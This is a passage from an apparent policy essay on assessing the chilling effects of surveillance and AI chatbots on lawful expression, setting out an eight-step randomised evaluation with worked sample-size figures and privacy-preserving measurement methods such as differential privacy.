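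### The argument for looking at everything together

In 2026, the UN special rapporteur Gina Romero called for assessments that are both precautionary and cumulative. A precautionary assessment can justify limiting a technology that could do serious damage, even without conclusive proof. A cumulative assessment considers all the surveillance people live under, whereas existing methods tend to examine one tool at a time.

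Effects too small to count individually can add up to one large enough to count. Suppose a city introduces ten surveillance systems over ten years, including face scanning, number-plate readers and software that reads social media, and each reduces attendance at protests by 1 per cent. An assessor who ignored any reduction below 2 per cent would approve all ten, but together they would reduce attendance by about 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The true loss might be larger if people mind being tracked across systems more than they mind each system alone, or smaller if the systems deter the same people.

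In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha distinguishes harm to individuals and harm to groups from societal harm, which damages an interest that everyone shares, such as democracy or the rule of law. She argues that the law mostly relies on individuals to complain, which fails for societal harm. People may not know that a system has affected them, or may have lost too little to bother suing. Some may not mind, because the harm falls on others. For example, a resident who never goes to protests gives up nothing when they shrink, but she still lives under a government that faces less opposition.

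Smuha borrows her remedies from environmental law, under which authorities can test the air without anyone first proving that a factory's smoke made them ill. She proposes compulsory impact assessments with public feedback, independent monitoring of AI's effects on society, and rights to get information and go to court without showing a personal injury. Such a right to go to court would have changed the outcome in *Laird*, or at least allowed the case to be heard on its merits.

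The analogy between chilling effects and air pollution is strongest for monitoring and weaker for enforcement. An inspector can measure sulphur dioxide in a unit that chemists agree on, but there is no agreed unit for missing speech. There is also no correct level of protest for a society, so a regulator couldn't calculate the shortfall.

### The case for narrow duties

Opponents of broad duties argue first that causation is hard to prove. Even Murray and colleagues, who are alarmed by surveillance, consider it untenable to separate the effect of one surveillance technique from the rest in Zimbabwe and Uganda. If they are right, it is hard to see how a regulator could fairly fine the company that supplied one technique. Penney and Salzberg disagreed about whether there had been a chill, even with precise monthly data on 48 articles. A company required to prevent a harm that experts cannot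 reliably detect would not know whether it had complied.

Measurement is also expensive. In the earlier example, face scanning cut each resident's chance of joining a protest from 5 to 4.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this drop with a survey, researchers would need roughly 28,000 people in that city and another 28,000 in a similar city without scanners. At $10 a response, the survey would cost more than half a million dollars. Counting protesters at the march costs far less, but rain or a rival event can spoil the comparison. A small town buying one camera system could reasonably refuse to pay for either, and if an official had to produce an estimate anyway, it would probably be unreliable.

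The most serious objection is that "civic discourse" has no fixed meaning, so a regulator who is free to decide what harms it can favour friends and punish critics. Schauer's argument applies here too, because fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, and a platform that is unsure what the regulator will count as a harm may delete lawful posts to be safe. A vague duty to protect free discussion could therefore narrow it. Companies that removed too much would, on paper, also be neglecting the risk to expression, but deleted posts rarely cause scandals that get a regulator's attention.

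These are good arguments against punishing companies for unproven chilling effects, but much weaker ones against investigating whether those effects exist. If the law recognises only proven harms and requires no one to collect evidence, the harm will stay unproven whether or not it is real, and the organisations best placed to collect the evidence will have every reason not to. A duty to gather and publish evidence, with no penalty for the findings, gives a hostile regulator less power to abuse. The duty could also apply only to large deployments, such as a national police database or a chatbot with tens of millions of users, where half a million dollars is a small part of the budget.

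Precaution is easier to justify for governments than for private companies. A police force chooses whether to buy face-scanning cameras, can try them in one district first, and can arrest the people they identify. Some crimes will go unsolved during a delay, and an assessment should count those too. But a city can still install the cameras after waiting a year for evidence, while activists who leave politics because of the cameras may not return once the city removes them.

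## How an AI assessment could measure chilling effects

There is no standard method for gathering this evidence. A police force or chatbot company that agreed to gather it could borrow methods from the studies of Wikipedia readers, Swiss internet users and petition writers, and from proposals for evaluating AI's effects on society.

### What evaluators have proposed

After workshops with thirty experts, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) divided the assessment of social impact into two parts in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*. The first covers effects that testers can examine in a model before anyone has chosen a use for it, such as bias and environmental impact. The second covers effects that appear only among people, such as changes in trust and autonomy, and chilling effects belong in this group. Solaiman and colleagues rightly warn that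 social impact is "not fully measurable or quantifiable", but researchers can still measure parts of it.

In the same year, Laura Weidinger and colleagues distinguished three levels of evaluation: a model's output, its interaction with people, and its effects on society. For chilling effects, the first level covers how often a model refuses, the second whether users stop asking after a refusal, and the third whether public debate becomes quieter. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues sorted more than 200 safety evaluations by level and found that most covered only output.

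Reports by AI developers are even less detailed. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored each from 0 to 3 on how much detail it gave about seven kinds of impact, such as bias and privacy. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The review left out society-level effects such as trust because these depend on how people use a model. One developer told the researchers that such evaluations often happen only if they help to sell the product, if they affect business metrics or "if regulation forces us".

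*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommended field tests, studies with human participants and analysis of usage data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still described the science of evaluating AI's effects on society as "emerging" and warned that diffuse consequences are hard to characterise with high confidence.

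Researchers have nevertheless measured other diffuse effects of chatbots. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes joint research with the MIT Media Lab that included a randomised trial. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for longer became slightly less lonely and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, so they were unlikely to blame it for their loneliness or report an incident.

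The closest precedent for measuring a chill caused by automation is a study of copyright enforcement. In *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?*, Matias, Mou and colleagues (2020) analysed about 5.2 million tweets from 9,818 accounts before and after each account received a takedown notice from a copyright enforcement bot. On average, the accounts tweeted less afterwards. The notices may not explain the whole drop, because people are more likely to attract one when they are tweeting unusually often, and many would have slowed down anyway. An assessor who controlled the timing of the notices could avoid this problem.

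### Eight steps and an example

Some steps in the following procedure come from the research agenda that Büchi and colleagues set out along with their theory of chilling effects. The other steps illustrate how an assessor might apply such research to a real product, and are not an established method.

| Step | In the research agenda? |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat and who perceives it | Yes, as a question for research |
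| 2. Choose a lawful behaviour to track | Yes, preferably through activity logs |
| 3. Record a baseline before launch | In part: it calls for repeated measurement |
| 4. Stagger or randomise the launch or notice | In part: it calls for experiments with control groups |
| 5. Measure awareness, perceived threat and behaviour separately | Yes |
| 6. Check whether activity moved elsewhere | No, illustration |
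| 7. Estimate the effect on the population, with its uncertainty | No, illustration |
| 8. Repeat | Yes |

Suppose a chatbot with 2,000,000 users announces that staff may review conversations, and 40 per cent of users become aware of this. Among them, the share who ask at least one political question a month falls from 30 to 28.5 per cent. The number of people who no longer ask is

2,000,000 × 0.40 × (0.300 − 0.285) = 12,000

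An incident count would be zero, because nobody has leaked a conversation, banned an account or arrested anyone. The company's usage figures would barely change. If the other users also ask at a rate of 30 per cent, the total falls from 600,000 people to 588,000, a drop of 2 per cent.

The 12,000 is also a net figure. If the notice made 3,000 defiant users start asking political questions, 15,000 others must have stopped.

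### The threat and the behaviour

The statement "Staff may review conversations" can suggest quite different dangers to different people. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) interviewed women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Nine worried that the government could access conversations about subjects such as abortion. Another participant shared an account with a partner, and the chatbot revealed the partner's health information. Others saw little risk because they didn't consider the subject especially sensitive.

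The assessor should first ask a few dozen users who they think will read their conversations and what might happen next. A promise never to give conversations to the police might reassure the women who feared the government, but it would do nothing about a prying partner. The wording of the notice may matter too. Büchi and colleagues expect people to be more easily chilled when they think the watcher is human or human-like, although the workplace experiments on this point had conflicting results.

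The behaviour being measured should be lawful, common enough to count and valuable enough that losing it would matter. Asking a political question meets all three conditions. Counting the users who ask at least one such question each month is better than counting questions, because a few people who ask hundreds could hide a change in everyone else's behaviour. The assessor should publish the definition before looking at the results, so that nobody can pick a subject afterwards to show that questions fell or that they didn't.

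Software would have to classify questions as political or not, and its errors could create a false drop in political questions. After the notice, someone who used to ask "Is the mayor corrupt?" may ask "How do cities investigate officials?" If the software misses the second question, it will record that the person stopped asking about politics when they only became more cautious. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre described activists making a similar change to their campaign materials. Assessors should therefore track wording as well as volume, and check the software's classifications by hand for users who consent.

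### A baseline and a staggered notice

*Using Human Rights Law to Inform States' Decisions to Deploy AI* argues that human rights law implicitly requires states to carry out an impact assessment before deploying AI. Starting early also matters for a practical reason, because assessors cannot record a baseline once users have heard about the deployment.

Several months of data would show how much the share of people asking political questions varies without the notice. If an election raises that monthly share from 30 to 33 per cent, 60,000 more people will ask, five times the number the notice deterred. A before-and-after comparison in an election month could easily miss the effect.

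To avoid this, the company could introduce the review policy in March for a randomly chosen half of its users and in June for the rest. Until June, both halves would see the same election and headlines. The company should delay the reviews as well as the notice for the second half, since it would be wrong to create a control group by reading people's conversations without telling them. In March, the second half could get a notice of the same length about something harmless, such as a new font, so that the company doesn't mistake annoyance at pop-ups for fear.

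People in the second half may still hear about it, and if they hold back too, the measured difference will shrink. Assigning whole cities instead of individuals would reduce word of mouth between the groups, but not the effect of national news.

### How many people the test needs

A smaller effect needs a larger sample. For a comparison of two equal groups, a common rule of thumb is

*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

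where *n* is the number of people in each group, *p* is the average share who ask and *d* is the difference to detect. It gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is none. To detect a fall from 30 to 28.5 per cent:

*n* ≈ 16 × 0.2925 × 0.7075 / 0.015² ≈ 14,700

(The 16 is a rounded figure. The more exact 15.7 gives about 14,400.)

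This would be enough if everyone in one group knew about the policy and nobody in the other did, but in the example only 40 per cent of users become aware of it. The assessor still has to compare everyone who got the notice with everyone who did not. Comparing users who read the notice with those who missed it would lose the benefit of randomisation, because people who read privacy notices are probably more careful to begin with. With the full groups, the fall is only 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 points, and the test needs about 93,000 people per group.

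Adjusting for the baseline can reduce the number of people needed, because people who asked political questions last month are more likely to ask them this month. If the correlation between the two months is 0.6, the adjustment removes 0.6², or 36 per cent, of the variation, and about 59,000 people per group would be enough.

Assigning whole cities is much more expensive, because people in the same city follow the same local news and tend to behave alike. The required sample grows by a factor of

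1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of users per city and ρ measures how alike they are. With 1,000 users per city and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 11. Without help from the baseline, the test would need slightly more than all 2,000,000 users.

A trial the size of Zhao and colleagues' could detect a fall in this behaviour only if it were at least about 10 percentage points. Most outside researchers will be unable to recruit enough people to detect a small chilling effect, but a large chatbot company could run the test on its existing users at little cost.

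Suppose the company puts 100,000 people in each group and finds a fall of 0.6 points, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way. Across all 2,000,000 users, that is an estimated 12,000 fewer people asking, with a range from 4,000 to 20,000. With 500,000 people in each group, the range narrows to roughly 8,400 to 15,600. The assessor should publish the range as well as the estimate, especially if the result is "no significant effect", because a small test with that result may not rule out that tens of thousands of people stopped asking.

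### Awareness, fear and behaviour

To find out why people asked less, the assessor should ask a random sample from each group whether they have heard of the policy, who they think can read their conversations, and how likely they think it is to cause them trouble. The Stanford Center for Digital Health's workshop summary, *AI Safety*, similarly recommends distinguishing chatbots' harmful outcomes from the mechanisms that cause them.

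Each combination of answers would lead to a different conclusion. If few people have heard of the policy, unchanged behavior is weak evidence of how they will react once they do. If people feel threatened but ask as many questions as before, they may be defiant or have nowhere else to go. If they ask fewer questions without feeling any more threatened, something other than fear may have put them off, or the survey questions may have covered the wrong threat.

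Büchi and colleagues recommend asking such questions close to when people use a service. But asking people who they think reads their conversations reminds them that somebody might, which could change how they use the service. The assessor should therefore survey people whose usage doesn't count towards the main result.

Outsiders can get some of this information without the company's help. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) proposes PuLSE, a method for monitoring a product's effects on society in real time through public social media posts. PuLSE might quickly show that users had noticed the review policy and were angry about it. It is less suited to finding users who went quiet in response, since it depends on people posting.

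### Did people ask somewhere else?

In a 2014 Norwegian survey that Büchi and colleagues cite, 26 per cent of people had chosen to talk face to face rather than electronically because they were unsure how others might use their data. Computer Weekly reports that the UN study of activists also found people moving to encrypted channels and virtual private networks.

If 9,000 of the 12,000 people deterred from asking the chatbot political questions take their questions to a search engine, only 3,000 go without an answer. The company loses 12,000 people's questions either way, but the loss to society is much smaller. Nobody can identify the 12,000 individually, because the number is estimated from the difference between two groups. Researchers could instead recruit volunteers from both groups who agree to share their activity on several services, and compare how many in each group asked a political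 question anywhere.

Such a panel would have to be very large to measure precisely what share of people move elsewhere. People who agree to share their browsing history are also unlikely to be those most afraid of staff reading their chats. A smaller panel could still show whether moving elsewhere is common, and interviews could show whether the alternative was any good. Someone who asks a trusted friend about an election instead of an AI may get a better or worse answer.

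### How bad is the loss?

Suppose 100,000 of the 800,000 users who know about the policy are immigrants without citizenship, and the share of them who ask political questions falls from 30 to 24 per cent. They then account for 6,000 of the 12,000. The other 6,000 come from the remaining 700,000 users, whose share falls by less than one point. Immigrants without citizenship would make up an eighth of the users but half of the loss, and they may have the most to fear and the fewest other ways to take part in politics.

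Assessors shouldn't assume they know which group will be affected most. *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017), Penney's Slate article about his survey of more than 1,200 Americans, said that women and young people may be affected more. In the Swiss survey, older people reported more restraint than younger ones. A company should not start recording immigration status to find out, but it could invite volunteers from groups at risk to take a separate test. That test would need thousands of people from each group to detect even fairly large effects.

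Severity also depends on how long the silence lasts. If half of the people still missing return each month, the total loss is 12,000 + 6,000 + 3,000 and so on, which approaches 24,000 person-months. If nobody returns for a year, the loss is 144,000. Both cases look identical in the first month, so the assessor has to measure again later. With a staggered launch, however, the control group disappears in June, so the company would have to keep a small group out of the review policy for longer to learn about lasting effects.

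Some losses remain even after people start asking again. Someone who missed a voter registration deadline because they were afraid to ask how to register can't go back and meet it. Organisations may lose things that a change of policy can't restore, such as the archives and experienced staff that Romero described. The company could test whether the chilling effect is reversible by ending the reviews for a random group and telling them so. If they don't start asking again, withdrawing a policy is a poor remedy, and there is a stronger case for caution before introducing one.

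The assessor also has to count gains in expression. According to DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a third of chatbot users tell chatbots things they keep from other people. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and has an interest in showing that people have a lot at stake, but the finding fits the earlier experiment in which patients disclosed more to a computer. A chatbot can therefore increase expression overall even if a notice about reviews reduces it.

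These effects come from different decisions. To judge the notice, the assessor compares the chatbot with and without reviews. To judge the chatbot itself, the assessor compares people's lives with and without it, which is closer to what Zhao and colleagues tested. A company that defends its review policy by pointing to how much people confide in its chatbot is using the wrong comparison, since they might confide even more without the reviews.

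Reviews may also bring benefits. If staff catch a user who is planning to harass a journalist, the journalist may feel safer publishing. Ghosh explains that the UN report recommends analysing a new technology's harm and usefulness in its specific context. This is more sensible than subtracting one count from another, because 12,000 unasked questions and one journalist who keeps working can't be measured in the same unit. Some restraint is also harmless, so a fall in questions about how to threaten officials shouldn't count as a loss.

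### A single score or a profile

Regulators and customers would find a single number convenient. They could compare products and set a limit, and a company would find it harder to draw attention only to its best results. But very different effects can produce the same number, as with these two invented notices, each sent to 2,000,000 users:

| | Notice A | Notice B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are aware of it | 40% | 4% |
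| Fall in the share of aware users who ask | 1.5 points | 15 points |
| Fewer people asking now | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Fewer people asking if everyone became aware | 30,000 | 300,000 |

The bottom row is based on the assumption that people who hear about a notice later react like those who heard first. Even if that is only roughly true, notice B is far more dangerous, because one newspaper article could multiply its effect. Rewriting notice B would probably do more good than rewriting notice A.

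A broader score would also need weights. Somebody would have to decide how many unasked questions equal one deleted account, or whether an immigrant's month of silence counts for more than a citizen's. These are political judgements, and a formula makes them harder to see.

A profile reports each measure separately: awareness, perceived threat, the fall in behaviour, how much of the lost behaviour moved elsewhere, how long the fall lasted, who was affected and what anyone gained. But a company can emphasise whichever measure looks best. The assessor could prevent this by choosing one headline figure in advance, such as the number of people who stopped asking, and publishing it with its range alongside the full profile.

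### Measuring people without watching them

Tracking who asks political questions is itself surveillance, so an assessment could cause the chilling effect it is meant to measure, including in the control group. In Tech Policy Press' *The Risks of the Observer Effect from Being Watched by AI*, a researcher describes a study in which participants learned that somebody was monitoring their social media use. Some then posted less often, expressed fewer emotions and tried to use more "appropriate" language.

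One way to reduce the intrusion is to have software read the conversations and show people only summaries of large groups of them. *Clio* (2024) describes such a system, which Anthropic built for its chatbot Claude. The system takes a random sample of conversations and extracts features such as what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out identifying details. It then groups similar conversations, drops small groups and checks the summaries for private information. One analysis covered a million conversations from a week in October 2024.

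These steps make it harder to identify anyone but do not guarantee anonymity. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) demonstrates ways to extract private information from such summaries. The filter could also distort a study of chilling effects. If the system drops any group with fewer than 50 conversations, a sensitive subject that falls from 60 to 45 will vanish from the results, as if everyone had stopped asking about it. One of the sampling methods in *Clio* gives more weight to long conversations, so if users asked about politics just as often but in shorter conversations, the subject would appear to decline.

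*Urania* (2025) investigates whether summaries of chatbot use can remain useful under differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that including or leaving out any one person makes hardly any difference to what gets published. Software provides this guarantee by adding random noise to results. A parameter called ε sets the strength of the protection. One person's data can make any published result at most *e*^ε times as likely, which is about 1.11 times when ε is 0.1.

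This is hard to achieve for written summaries but easy for a count, such as the number of people who asked a political question, because each user can change the count by at most one. At an ε of 0.1, the noise would typically be about 14 people, which is trivial next to 12,000. The company could therefore produce its headline figure without written summaries of anyone's conversations. The protection weakens as the company publishes more figures about the same people, so it should choose a few and stick to them.

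Differential privacy of this kind protects users from readers of the results, but not from the company, which still holds the data. For stronger protection, the app could add the noise on each user's phone. Half the time it would report truthfully whether the user had asked a political question that month, and otherwise it would report yes or no at random, so no single report would reveal much. A fall from 30 to 28.5 per cent would then appear as a fall from 40 to 39.25 per cent, so the simple comparison would need about 68,000 people per group instead of 14,700. Adding noise on the phone would do little to protect users if the company kept their conversations on its servers anyway.

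### Access, climate and publicity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that AI companies should publish regular transparency reports on harm, as social media companies do. They point out that the reports would need only statistics from a small sample of conversations, and that software could do much of the work. Their proposal covers harmful outputs, so it would miss questions that users were too afraid to ask. Companies could add usage trends for sensitive subjects to the same reports, but letting independent researchers choose the behaviour to study, assign the groups and publish the result even if it embarrasses the company would be more valuable.

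Company data also leaves out people who avoid the chatbot entirely because of the review policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI, though most of them have reasons other than fear.

Randomisation separates the effect of the notice from that of the political climate, because both groups live in the same climate, but the size of the notice's effect may still depend on it. The same notice might silence hardly anyone in a quiet year and many people in the month after police arrest somebody over a chatbot conversation. So the 12,000 applies only to one notice at one time, and it leaves out any chill that already affected both groups. The assessor should repeat the test after a change of policy or a major news story, and in other countries before the product launches there.

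Repeating a survey can also show that little has changed. Büchi and colleagues report that Norwegian surveys in 2014 and 2019 gave very similar results on whether people held back because of surveillance, although public awareness of data collection had grown in between.

Publishing an assessment could frighten people who had never heard of the reviews. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), people used a chatbot with a panel that helped them manage private information. Seven participants said the experience made them think more about privacy or become more cautious with chatbots. One began to remove or fake personal details in her prompts. This may be sensible, since the chatbot could still write her emails, but similar caution about political questions would add to the chilling effect.

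The company could publish its plan without naming the group assignments, wait until everyone has received the notice, and then release the results with an exact account of what staff can see. Secrecy would be a poor solution, because users have a right to know who can read their conversations, and a leak would probably alarm them more than a notice. If the reviews cover only conversations that users report, saying so might bring back some of the 12,000.
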